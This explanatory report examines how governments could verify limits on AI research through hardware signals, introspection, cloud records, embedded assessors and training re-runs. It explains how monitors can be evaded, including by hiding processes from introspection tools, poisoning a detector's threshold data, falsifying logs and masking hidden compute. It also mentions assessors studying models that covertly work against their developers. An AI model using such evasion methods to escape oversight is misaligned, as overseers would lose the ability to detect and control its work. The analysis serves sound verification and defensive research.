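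Physical signals can reveal a model's structure without slowing the chip. According to Rahman and Tajdari, Maia and colleagues showed in 2022 that the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable reveals how a neural network's layers are arranged. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work by Xiao and colleagues (2026) on recovering a model's architecture at long range from the GPU's electromagnetic emissions. Other researchers have reconstructed users' text from how some models route tokens among specialized groups of weights.

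Most research on hardware signals comes from people studying how to steal secrets. It shows that chips leak far more about a workload than a label such as "training". But the owners of the models in these demonstrations were generally not trying to disguise their work, while an operator facing a verifier would have a reason to.

A verifier could use a recovered architecture to check a declaration. If the operator said a group of chips was serving a particular medical model, and the signals indicated a network with twice as many layers, the verifier would have good reason to question the declaration. The operator might refuse to allow such detailed measurements because the architecture of an unreleased model is a trade secret, though a slow power reading would reveal much less about it.

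Knowing the architecture would also help little with the example experiment, because the agent trained the same model with the old update rule and with rule B. A different rule might change the signal during the weight update, but none of these studies tested whether an observer could tell one training method from another.

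## Whether hardware observations can be turned into a record of research

A power reading can support the claim that a chip is training a model. To enforce research restrictions, a verifier would have to infer from such observations that, for example, an agent tested a new way to cut training costs. Computer security researchers have spent 25 years trying to extract high-level facts from low-level observations, and their experience helps show how far a verifier could get.

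In 2001, two computer scientists at the University of Michigan proposed running ordinary operating systems inside virtual machines and placing security services underneath, where intruders could not easily reach them. They called one of the main difficulties the semantic gap. An operating system deals with files, users and programs, while a hypervisor deals with disk blocks, memory addresses and interrupts. If somebody changes a password file, the hypervisor can record that certain disk blocks changed, but to identify them as the password file it needs information about how that operating system arranges files on the disk.

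Recording a virtual machine's activity was easier than interpreting the record. A log for replaying the machine, like the one ReVirt later kept, needs only the inputs and their timing. It is harder for an investigator to work out which network connection led to a changed password file, and the Michigan researchers warned that this might be impossible if the intruder had modified the operating system.

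### Rebuilding a list of programs from memory

Intrusion detectors inside a computer could observe its activity in detail, but an intruder could switch them off. Detectors on the network were harder to attack, but gave only indirect evidence of what was happening inside the computer. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes a prototype, Livewire, that was designed to combine a detailed view with protection from intruders. It ran outside a virtual machine and read the machine's memory through the hypervisor.

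Raw memory is a long series of numbers. To turn it into a list of running programs, an introspection tool typically works in four steps:

1. It gets the layout of a program's record from the operating system's source code or debugging information, including which bytes hold the program's name.
2. It finds the first record, whose address is also in the debugging information.
3. It reads the name and the address of the next record.
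4. It follows these addresses from record to record until it reaches the end of the list.

Livewire used a library to work out the state of a virtual machine from outside, and this library had to match the operating system inside the machine. Once the library existed, most of the routine checks took fewer than 50 lines of code each. One of them, the "lie detector", queried the virtual machine for information such as its list of running programs and compared the result with what Livewire had worked out from outside. If an intruder had altered the machine's own tools to hide a program, the two lists would differ.

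### When the observed system breaks the pattern

Garfinkel and Rosenblum acknowledged that an intruder who altered the operating system's internal structures could mislead Livewire. Eleven years later, Jain, Baig and colleagues reviewed the later tools in *SoK* (2014) and found that all of them implicitly assumed a benign operating system. The assumption was awkward, since people often used introspection precisely because they did not trust the operating system.

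Hiding a program from such a tool can be simple. Linux keeps one list of programs for display and a separate structure for deciding which program runs next. An intruder can remove a program from the list but leave it in the other structure, so the program keeps running but a tool that follows the list never finds it. A more ambitious intruder can swap two fields in every record after the tool has learned the layout, so the tool reads the wrong bytes.

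Jain and colleagues therefore divided the problem in two. The weak semantic gap is the engineering task of interpreting a system that behaves as expected, which they considered largely solved. The strong semantic gap, which remained open, is interpreting a system that may be trying to deceive the observer.

Some tools partly resist deception by relying on fields that an intruder can't change without crashing the machine, which would also stop the program the intruder is trying to hide. Researchers find these fields by altering one after another on a test machine and noting which changes crash it.

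A verifier of AI research faces the strong gap, and in some ways its position is worse than Livewire's, because an AI company writes train.py itself and can rearrange it at any time, while Livewire's intruder had to work around an operating system that other people had written.

Livewire also had access to memory, which has to contain some record of each program because the operating system needs one to run it, while a power cable carries no such record. A device that copied an accelerator's memory, as in the flexHEG proposal, would come closer to introspection. It might recover parts of the code or of an agent's prompts, but the operator would have good reason to object.

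Someone can also defeat a monitor by tampering with the recordings it learns from. The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* learns from recordings of permitted work. It uses part of them to set its alarm threshold at a level that 5% of the permitted readings exceed. When the researcher added 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings used for the threshold, the threshold rose so much that the monitor missed all of one run that hid training beside inference. The monitor raised no extra false alarms and still caught ordinary training over 99% of the time, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

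### From electric current to forbidden research

The verifier's reasoning has four steps, and the evidence gets weaker with each one.

Inferring that a chip is training a model is the step with the best experimental support. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Rahman and Tajdari, and Gargiulo and Kulp, have since shown that classifiers can usually recognize training, though not under every disguise. A model can't learn without updating its weights, so an operator can disguise the updates but can't remove them.

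That makes training hard to hide, but other work can still be made to look like it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five kinds of work that were not training, including inference requests that arrived in regular bursts, and their detectors labelled all five as training. They also point out that a decoy can carry out the weight update and throw away the result. A more detailed probe that looked for the update would therefore not solve the problem. An operator could use decoys to hide a real violation among false alarms, though it would have to pay for the computing.

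There is partial evidence that hardware observations can show that a chip is training a particular model. Some demonstrations have recovered a model's layers or family, and researchers have used power measurements to identify programs on supercomputers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* points out that the supercomputer studies assumed the operator was not hiding anything, so they address what Jain and colleagues call the weak gap.

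**The training belongs to this particular experiment.** None of the hardware studies discussed here has tried to show this. In the example, the verifier would have to determine that the 64 accelerators were being used to compare rule B with the old rule rather than, say, to repeat a run with different data. The code and settings would show this immediately, but they come from the operator.

Better sensors alone cannot establish whether the agreement forbids the experiment, because the answer can depend on what people already knew, which chip measurements do not record. Suppose a university class repeated the experiment as an exercise a year after rule B appeared in a public paper. The students could run the same code on the same number of chips, and every meter would give the same readings. An agreement that restricted only new methods would permit the class exercise but forbid the company's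 original experiment.

Livewire's lie detector doesn't help with this last step either. It worked by comparing two lists of running programs from different sources, but hardware observations include no description of an experiment's purpose to compare with the company's.

### Two hard cases

The agent's 2,000 model calls in the example are inference, and so are the replies the same company sends to its customers. The agent sent the model about 20 tokens for every token it received, which would make its traffic look different from a chatbot conversation with short questions. But a customer's coding agent also rereads long files and past messages before writing a few lines, so it could produce a similar ratio.

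An inference engine also commonly processes requests from several users at once to make better use of the chip. A single power reading could then cover both a researcher's request for a new training method and a customer's request to repair a website. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labels both as work other than training, so even a classifier that is always right might not help the verifier find the agent.

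Small experiments are the other hard case. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier still struggled with some disguises, all of which used a single GPU. It did worst on those that diluted a low-compute form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights. This weakness matters little for a limit on frontier training, which needs thousands of chips, but it matters more for research. The example experiment would take 16 days on one chip, and many useful tests are much smaller.

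In his June 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions, Scher writes that he knows of no method that could reliably find every eight-GPU cluster in the world. About half of the innovations in the analysis he cites needed less capacity than such a cluster provides. However, practitioners report that many ideas work in small tests and fail in large ones, and Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues showing that the benefits of several of the most important algorithmic improvements vary with scale. A serious research project would therefore probably need larger tests eventually, and these are easier to detect.

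How much this helps depends on how much computing power limits AI research, and Scher says this has not been publicly established. If agents could find good methods from small tests alone, a verifier that monitored only large clusters would miss most of the work.

### Reading the code instead

Scher's 28 mechanisms fall into four groups, aimed at secret projects, declared companies, declared chips, and the spread of dangerous models and knowledge. Many have nothing to do with computers, such as paying whistleblowers or interviewing researchers. Seven depend directly on code, computing records or the work that chips do. The last column gives each one's rank within its group, based on Scher's informal judgment of costs and benefits.

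| Mechanism | What inspectors or their software would check | Main difficulty | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted code review | Code, and possibly experiment logs and research documents | Proving that every review happened and that nobody tricked the reviewing model | 1st of 12 |
| Recordkeeping and disclosure | Code changes, computing workloads, meeting notes | Weaker evidence than having auditors on site | 10th of 12 |
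| Review of training methods | Code for training runs on monitored clusters | Does not reach secret data centers | 1st of 5 |
| Monitoring of inference content | Prompts, tool use and outputs | Disguised requests, and proving that monitoring is complete | 2nd of 5 |
| Review of training data | Data used in each run | Defining and detecting forbidden improvements | 3rd of 5 |
| Broad chip-use monitoring | Signs such as power draw, memory use and the user's organization | Most realistic definitions of restricted research do not match types of chip activity | 4th of 5 |
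| Approved models only | Which model each chip is running | Showing that an approved model cannot do restricted research | 5th of 5 |

The mechanisms that examine code and text rank above the one that classifies chip activity. Scher expects automated code review and inference monitoring to be among the best ways to check declared companies. A reviewing model could read all of a company's train.py and report to inspectors only that it contained a new training algorithm, so the company would not have to show them the method. But the verifier would still need evidence that train.py was the code that ran.

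Scher considers recordkeeping easier to introduce than permanent auditors, and probably more acceptable to companies, but it provides weaker evidence because the company keeps the records and inspectors ask for only a selection of them. He suggests comparing the records with things inspectors can check, such as released products. Although recordkeeping ranks low, the records are still useful because code review would use many of them. The low rank suggests that somebody has to examine the records routinely instead of waiting until they suspect something.

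Reviewing the methods used in large training runs can reveal research done in small experiments that went undetected. Suppose a company develops rule B on a secret server. To get much benefit from rule B, the company would want to use it in a large training run, and most large clusters would be monitored. Reviewers could compare the code for that run with methods known when the agreement began, and they would find rule B.

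This works only if the violator needs a monitored cluster, so it would not catch a state that both developed and used rule B in secret facilities. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem overall. Reviewers would also have to decide whether an unfamiliar method was relevant to frontier AI or only to something like reading X-rays.

### Writing the rule around the measurement

Arguably, governments should set limits that inspectors can measure, as they do with speed limits, rather than try to establish purpose. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers such a regime, based on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. States would limit training runs and track new chips, but people could use existing AI models freely, on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous.

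To check the training limit, the verifier would need to know whether chips were training and how much computation they had done, but not why. *How to Catch a GPU* finds such limits fairly robust for chips that inspectors already monitor. Each chip is monitored separately, so lowering the threshold does not by itself make the checks fail. If inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, the data center can turn them off, which is easier to confirm than any description of a workload. The search for hidden chips fails first as the threshold falls, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings.

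The price of a measurable rule is that it catches some harmless work and misses some research that the agreement was meant to stop:

| Rule | Restricted work it could permit | Harmless work it could forbid |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10^24 FLOP | The example experiment, which uses about one seven-hundredth of the limit | A very large model for weather forecasting |
| No training on any monitored chip | An agent that invents a training method for someone to test elsewhere | Adapting a small model to read X-rays |
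| A monthly limit on each company's total computing | Any research that fits within the limit | Serving more customers after reaching the limit |
| Only approved models may run | AI research by an approved model | A new medical model that is waiting for approval |

Lowering the draft treaty's approval threshold for training would cover more AI research, but also more unrelated work. A facility with 10,000 accelerators could run the example experiment 625 times a day without needing approval. To cover those runs, the threshold would have to fall from 10^22 FLOP to below about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. A hospital would then need approval to adapt a model on eight accelerators for a little over two days.

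Some governments might accept that burden during an emergency. It would be harder to defend over several years, particularly under an agreement that promised to leave applied work alone. Exempting hospitals would help, but inspectors would then have to check that a hospital's computing jobs were medical, which again requires knowing the purpose of the work.

Fixed limits also become too loose as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If 10^24 FLOP is the right limit today, keeping models equally limited after two years would require a threshold of about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP at the slow end of that range and 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP at the fast end. The latter is less than the example experiment uses.

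Barnett therefore thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. Governments can enforce a compute limit without knowing what an experiment is for, but the limit may not work for long unless someone also controls the experiments that reduce the compute needed for training.

### When inference needs monitoring

Whether people can freely run existing models depends on what those models can do. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a directly harmful system, or could be modified to do so. If such models exist, he argues, governments have to monitor inference as well as training. They could look for prohibited uses, such as AI research or biological weapons development, or allow chips to run only approved models that aren't dangerous.

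Monitoring would also have to reach much smaller sites, because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Deleting the model would not undo this, because nobody knows how to prove to another state that no copy remains. Barnett therefore thinks that not training such models in the first place would be far less burdensome.

It may already be late for that. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of its research and development, which suggests that current models help substantially but does not show that they could produce a catastrophically dangerous successor. Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how to measure when a model becomes capable of that.

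An approved-models rule would let the verifier leave prompts unread, but only if the models on the list couldn't do restricted research. As an example of how an agreement might try to ensure this, Scher describes limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. He adds that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A model that passed might still be capable of restricted research if someone gave it better tools or further training.

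Such a rule would also exclude the coding models that many customers want. Governments could approve those models anyway, but then a customer's request to speed up a program and an agent's request to speed up training would go to the same model on the same chips. A person or a classifier would have to read the requests to tell them apart.

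## Whether separate owners of machines and research make records more credible

The AI developer under inspection usually holds the text of its agents' requests and can rewrite it, so a verifier would want a second record kept by someone else. Split control, in which one firm owns and runs the machines and another does AI research on them, can provide one. If the developer in the example experiment rented its 64 accelerators, the cloud company would have its own record of those six hours, and the developer would not have the password needed to change it.

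Heim and colleagues argue that governments should give cloud companies this role by law. They compare cloud companies to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to board some people. As a record keeper, a cloud company would store who used its machines and how much, and in many cases would release this information only when a warrant or another legal duty required it. As a verifier, it would check its customers' identities and whether their work matched what they had declared.

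One argument for relying on cloud companies' records is that AI companies have growing incentives to obscure what they report about themselves. Cloud companies are also a convenient place to check, because each typically serves several AI firms, and the number that can support frontier AI is far smaller than the number of banks that run similar checks on their customers.

### What takes two firms to falsify

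Suppose the developer deletes job 88213 from its scheduler and the agent's trace from its orchestration software. The cloud company's records still show that account R7 had 64 accelerators from 08:58 to 15:03. A verifier that compares both firms' records will find about 384 accelerator-hours that the developer paid for and can't explain. To remove the mismatch, the developer would need help from somebody at the cloud company, who might refuse, ask for money or call the regulator.

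Splitting control between a cloud company and a developer makes records more credible only for facts that both firms record. It makes it hard to hide that computing took place, but the developer can still lie about what the computing was for without anyone's help, because the cloud company has no record of the task.

Even what the cloud company knows about hours of use depends on the contract. If a customer rents 64 accelerators by the hour, the invoice shows when the customer used them. If the customer reserves 10,000 accelerators for three years, the invoice may be the same every month whether the chips are training a model or sitting idle, so the company would have to measure their activity another way.

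### Four ways to divide the layers

The table shows who would control each layer under typical contracts.

| Logging layer | Rented virtual machines | Rented bare metal | Data center dedicated to one developer | Developer owns the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator firmware updates | Provider | Mostly provider | Usually provider | Developer |
| Network and management hardware | Provider | Provider | Usually provider, sometimes shared | Developer |
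| Hypervisor or operating system beneath the work | Provider | Developer | Depends on the contract, often developer | Developer |
| Job scheduler | Developer, on machines the provider assigns | Developer | Either | Developer |
| Inference gateway | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Agent orchestration | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

The provider can record the most independently when it rents out virtual machines, though pass-through and confidential computing hide much of the content. On bare metal, the provider loses the hypervisor but keeps the management controllers and the network. In a dedicated data center, the provider may control similar equipment, but it has only one customer there, which may have helped design the building and may have its own engineers on site.

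None of these contracts gives the provider control of the gateway or the agent software used for internal research. In every column, then, only the company doing the research writes the records that describe the experiment in words, because those records come from these two layers.

Separate ownership also doesn't guarantee separate control. A property company might own the building and supply the electricity while the AI developer installs the servers and holds every password. The property company could tell a verifier how much power the building used, but it wouldn't control any of the six layers.

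### Which arrangement the frontier developers use

In 2024, Heim and colleagues observed that many leading AI companies either ran large data centers themselves or had close partnerships with companies that did. OpenAI's partner was Microsoft, and Anthropic's were Amazon and Google. Announcements from the companies during 2025 showed the renters adding more providers:

| Developer | Arrangement at the end of 2025 | Other firms involved |
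|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented, with some very large sites built mainly for its use | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon |
| Anthropic | Rented, including a dedicated Amazon cluster | Amazon, Google, Microsoft; Fluidstack was to build further sites for it |
| Google | Owned | None needed for its main models |
| Meta | Mostly owned, with some rented capacity | CoreWeave; funds managed by Blue Owl as part-owner of one site |
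| xAI | Mostly owned | Outside investors helped to finance the chips |

OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, which gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI. The following week, OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Also in October, Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million of Google's chips, while describing Amazon as its primary training partner. Developers have been signing such contracts every few months, so a verifier would need an up-to-date register of them.

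Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is an example of separate ownership without separate control. Under a deal announced in October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture developing the site. But Meta leases the buildings and manages the property, so Blue Owl would be a poor source of evidence about what Meta's accelerators were doing.

Separate ownership could make records more credible for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would help much less with Google, Meta and xAI. Google would record Anthropic's work as an outside party, but no other company would be recording Google's own research. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules even if a company labelled its computing "internal provisions" or declined to call itself a customer. Google would then have to keep records of its own research, but it would still write them itself.

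### Providers with a stake in their customers

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, and Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which Google also partly owns. If an accurate log led a regulator to halt a customer's research, these cloud providers could lose money on their stakes as well as their sales.

Sales alone can give a cloud provider a reason to comply if an AI developer asks it to delete a few log entries. In January 2026, Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for roughly 45% of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts.

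Cloud providers also have reasons to be honest. An employee could expose falsified logs, and other customers might then leave. A provider that leaves hours off an invoice also loses the payment for them. But it could bill its customer correctly and send the verifier a different file. The verifier should therefore ask for the records behind the invoices and published accounts, which financial auditors and tax authorities also have reason to examine.

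A provider that competes with its customer may be less inclined to cover up for it. Google, for example, sells computing to Anthropic and develops rival models, although it also owns shares in Anthropic, which give it a reason to protect the company. But a developer has more reason to encrypt its work and limit what the provider can measure when the provider is a competitor, so a competing provider may have less to report.

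### Experiments spread across several clouds

When a developer uses several cloud providers, a verifier has more sources of records, but each provider sees only part of the developer's work. Suppose an agreement limits a developer to 100,000 accelerator-hours of experiments a month, and the developer uses 40,000 at each of three providers. All three keep honest records and report usage well within the limit, but the total is 120,000.

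Research is easier to divide this way than a large training run, which requires constant data exchange that is slow between distant data centers. Fifty tests, each of a different training method, do not have to exchange data until the agent compares the results, so each cloud company could host about seventeen of them.

Somebody therefore has to add up the records. Seferis and Fist (2025) call the practice of splitting work to stay below a reporting threshold "compute structuring" and think that detecting it is probably feasible. The cloud companies could report to the regulator without showing their customer lists to each other, but the reports would need a few things in common:

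- an identity check that links a developer's subsidiaries and research partners to the developer;
- a common unit, because an hour on one company's chip may involve several times as much arithmetic as an hour on another's;
- a way to trace resold capacity, since cloud companies rent from one another and could report the same chips twice, or each assume that the other had reported them.

Even if the total were perfect, a company with one small data center of its own could run the sensitive experiments there and everything else in the cloud.

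### Two firms under one government

A US agency investigating an American developer could demand records from the developer's cloud company. The developer couldn't order the cloud company to lie, and the agency could punish either firm if their records conflicted. Matching records from the two firms would therefore give a domestic regulator good evidence that the computing took place as described.

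A Chinese verifier has to consider that the US government might break the agreement. It could direct both firms to support the same false account, perhaps under a secrecy order. The two matching records would then be little more credible than one. Involving a second company would still add people who might reveal the deception, but most would be citizens of the state that gave the order. Separate ownership still has a more modest use, because a government that intends to keep the agreement can use its cloud companies to catch a developer that is secretly breaking it.

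Using a data center abroad may not solve this problem. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compiled public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. A state can claim legal authority over a data center because the building is on its territory, or because the company running it is one of its nationals. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

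American companies ran 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies ran 8% of all projects, with 5% of the investment, though Richardson and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate. They could not identify who ran projects worth 36% of the total. The percentages are rough because they used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and their data ends in 2024.

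A legal claim also doesn't guarantee actual control, which depends on a state's power to enforce its orders, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. If an American developer rented accelerators in India from an American cloud company, Indian police could enter the building, seize disks or cut off the power. But the people with the administrator passwords might be in Seattle, where they could delete the logs or refuse to decrypt them. The US government could order the company to produce the logs, but it could not send inspectors into the building without India's consent.

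The Indian location would help a Chinese verifier somewhat. If India were willing to help, its officials could count the servers and read the electricity meter without asking Washington. But the account names and job times would still come from one American company reporting on another.

A provider's records would be most credible if the provider came from a state with no reason to protect the developer's government. If a Chinese company ran the machines for an American developer, Chinese inspectors would have much less reason to suspect a joint cover-up. But the developer would worry about the security of its models, and the US government would probably forbid the arrangement. Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, where American firms usually run the machines.

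### Assessors inside the developer

A cloud company normally has no access to the layers that describe research, so a verifier could instead separate the people who read the records from the people who write them. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a trial of this approach with four outside organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

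The access differs for each organization. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's terms at length, and the table summarizes them.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access for the first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems, flagged behavior |
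| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software |

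A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. A rollout is a step-by-step record of a model's attempt at a task, so it is close to a raw log of what the model did. METR can sample rollouts and set its own priorities within the chosen run. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will also receive results from reinforcement learning runs, with the available reasoning traces and rewards.

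The assessors therefore get some raw records, but only for particular models, runs or periods. OpenAI's descriptions of their access do not list the job scheduler's database, the cloud companies' billing records or a full feed of the inference gateway. Nobody gets the company's internal Slack messages, as Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

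This is much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for access equivalent to an employee's. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo thinks an independent assessment needs all the relevant data, logs and documents, even if the developer is trying to hide something unfavorable. OpenAI replied to the criticism by saying that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

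Some of the limits would be especially awkward in an agreement on AI research. OpenAI has agreed not to hide information from Apollo merely because it is unfavorable, but it may withhold information to protect intellectual property. A company would want to protect a new training method such as rule B as intellectual property, but a verifier would be looking for such methods.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo may suggest others. If an interviewee mentions an undisclosed project, Apollo can't publish the information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

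That right to describe obstacles is one of the more useful parts of the arrangement for outsiders, because it at least lets them discount the eventual findings for any obstacles Apollo reports. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right essential to the pilot, in which six people will work within OpenAI for four months. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported a complaint by Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, that OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training".

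Assessors can also have financial ties. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Goodfire is more like a contractor than an inspector.

More access would also give investigators more to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts the earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

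An embedded assessor can read the reasoning behind an experiment, which a cloud company usually can't, but the developer decides which systems the assessor can open. Under terms like METR's, an assessor examining the largest reinforcement learning run would have no reason to look at job 88213. If the developer had left the job out of its records, the assessor might never learn that it had run.

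## Whether detailed records can be tied to independent ones

A verifier could combine layers by checking detailed records from the operator against evidence that the operator doesn't control. *Verification for International AI Governance* supports this general approach, because every verification tool is imperfect and a combination of tools can cover for the weaknesses of each. To get a false entry in the agent's trace past the verifier, the operator would also have to make it agree with the chips' working hours and with the results the verifier gets by running the code again.

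### One identifier in four records

In the example experiment, a shared identifier could link the records like this:

1. At 08:10, the orchestration software registers the agent's task and receives the identifier J-5521, much as a job does in OpenAI's Control Room. It sends the verifier a hash of the task description.
2. The software attaches J-5521 to each of the 2,000 model requests, and the gateway stores it with the text.
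3. At 08:57, the agent submits train.py. The scheduler numbers the job 88213 and stores J-5521 beside that number.
4. At 09:00, a small program on each server passes J-5521 to the eight accelerators, which include it in their signed readings until 15:00.

The last step needs the secure meter that nobody has yet built. Even with such a meter, the identifier helps the verifier find records that ought to agree but proves little, because the accelerator signs whatever identifier the operator's software supplies. The evidence comes from what the accelerator can establish without that software: its own number, the time and the amount of work.

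Suppose a researcher logs in to the same servers at 16:00 and repeats the experiment with a different setting, bypassing the scheduler. The records for accelerators 0401–0464 would then disagree:

| Record | Activity that day | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trace | One experiment, 09:00–15:00 | 384 |
| Gateway | One command to start a six-hour job | 384 |
| Scheduler | Job 88213, 09:00–15:00 | 384 |
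| Signed device readings | Active 09:00–15:00 and 16:00–22:00 | 768 |

The operator's three records agree only because all three omit the second run. The comparison can also expose a harmless experiment that the operator invented to fill a gap in a project's history, because the trace would list accelerator hours that were never used.

A more careful operator would report the extra hours as part of a permitted job. To catch this, Baker and colleagues suggest calculating how long the declared work should have taken. The verifier divides the number of operations in the job by the number a chip can do in an hour at a realistic efficiency. But efficiency ranges from below 1% of a chip's theoretical speed to around 90%, and training commonly reaches about 50%. Suppose the operator declares a permitted training job of 2,304 accelerator-hours, which a facility with 10,000 accelerators supplies in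 about 14 minutes. That total is what the verifier would expect at 50% efficiency. If the operator's engineers have secretly reached 60%, the job needs only 1,920 accelerator-hours, leaving 384 for hidden work, enough for the example experiment.

### An accurate record with a false purpose

Suppose a researcher, not the agent, thinks of rule B and wants to hide the reason for testing it. The researcher gives the agent this task: "Check that servers 1–8 compute correctly. Train the same model with these two update rules and report both errors." The agent writes train.py, starts the job and reports errors of 2.31 and 2.38.

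The trace, requests, scheduler entry and device readings all match, and nobody has edited them. Running train.py again would give similar errors. A week later, the company starts using rule B to train its main models.

Someone who read the code might wonder why a hardware check needed an unfamiliar update rule. But they would have to know that rule B was new, and none of the four records includes that.

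### Running part of the work again

Matching hours do not prove that the chips ran train.py. To check this, the verifier can repeat part of the declared work and compare the results.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to tie detailed records to independent ones for large training runs. Each chip's firmware would copy and hash the model weights in its memory, much as the separate guarantee processor in a flexHEG would. It would do this at random moments, because an operator that could predict them could swap in false weights just beforehand. The operator would keep the copies, along with a "training transcript" containing the settings, the data and the weights saved during training.

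The run's settings and data almost entirely determine its weights, and a chip may hold billions of them. Shavit therefore thinks it plausible that an operator would find it very hard to construct a false transcript that led to the same weights.

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier would repeat only a sample. For train.py, the check could work as follows:

1. During the job, the operator saves the weights every six minutes, which divides the six hours into 60 intervals. It sends the verifier hashes of the code, data and saved weights.
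2. After the job, the verifier picks three intervals at random.
3. The operator loads the code, the data for those intervals and the weights from the start and end of each into computers that both sides trust.
4. The verifier checks these files against the hashes, then runs each interval from its starting weights and compares the result with the saved weights at the end.
5. If a chip's firmware copied any weights during the job, the verifier checks that they fit the same transcript.

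The operator sends the hashes before the verifier chooses three intervals, so it cannot prepare only those three. Rerunning three intervals would take about 19 accelerator-hours, a twentieth of the original job, and the verifier has to allow for small differences in chip arithmetic.

If the operator had invented the entire transcript, checking one interval would probably reveal it. A transcript that joined pieces of two real training runs would be harder to catch. Only the interval containing the join would be false, so a check of three random intervals would have a 5% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues suggest also running tests that take little compute on every interval, such as a check for sudden jumps in the weights. Other defenses prevent the operator from choosing the starting weights or the order of the data. Researchers have tested these methods only in limited experiments.

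The training code could cheat too. Instead of learning from the data, train.py could read finished weights hidden in the data and copy them into the model. One defense is to require training code to follow a fixed structure:

g_i = ∇_W L(f_{W_i}(X_i))

W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i)

W_i is the weights at step i, X_i is a batch of data, f is the model and L is its error. The gradient g_i is how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The update rule u uses the gradients computed so far to determine the change in the weights. The verifier's own program would connect these parts, so the code could not simply overwrite the weights.

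In the example, rule B is u. The structure would therefore confine the idea the agreement may forbid to one short piece of code, which Baker and colleagues suggest could be limited to fewer than 10,000 characters. An automated reviewer could compare that code with published rules, which might be the best way to catch the false hardware check, but the code is also the company's trade secret.

The firmware part of the scheme can miss small experiments. In Shavit's worked example, each chip copies its weights about once every ten days. At that rate, the 64 accelerators would make an average of 1.6 copies in six hours, with a 20% chance of making none. Doubling the rate would reduce that chance to about 4%. But for an hour-long job on eight accelerators to have a 95% chance of producing at least one copy, each chip would need to average about nine copies a day. Each copy briefly stops the chip,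 and possibly the rest of the job. Shavit designed the scheme for large runs and states that it does not apply to small-scale training.

### Computers that both sides trust

The re-run is useful only if the verifier trusts the result and the operator trusts that its code will not leak. Baker and colleagues propose a cluster in which the verifier supplies the computers and protects them from tampering. The operator controls the space around them, supervises their use and limits what information leaves, perhaps to a yes or no for each test.

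In 2024, Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". *Verification for International AI Governance*, however, describes a scheme with such infrastructure as possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

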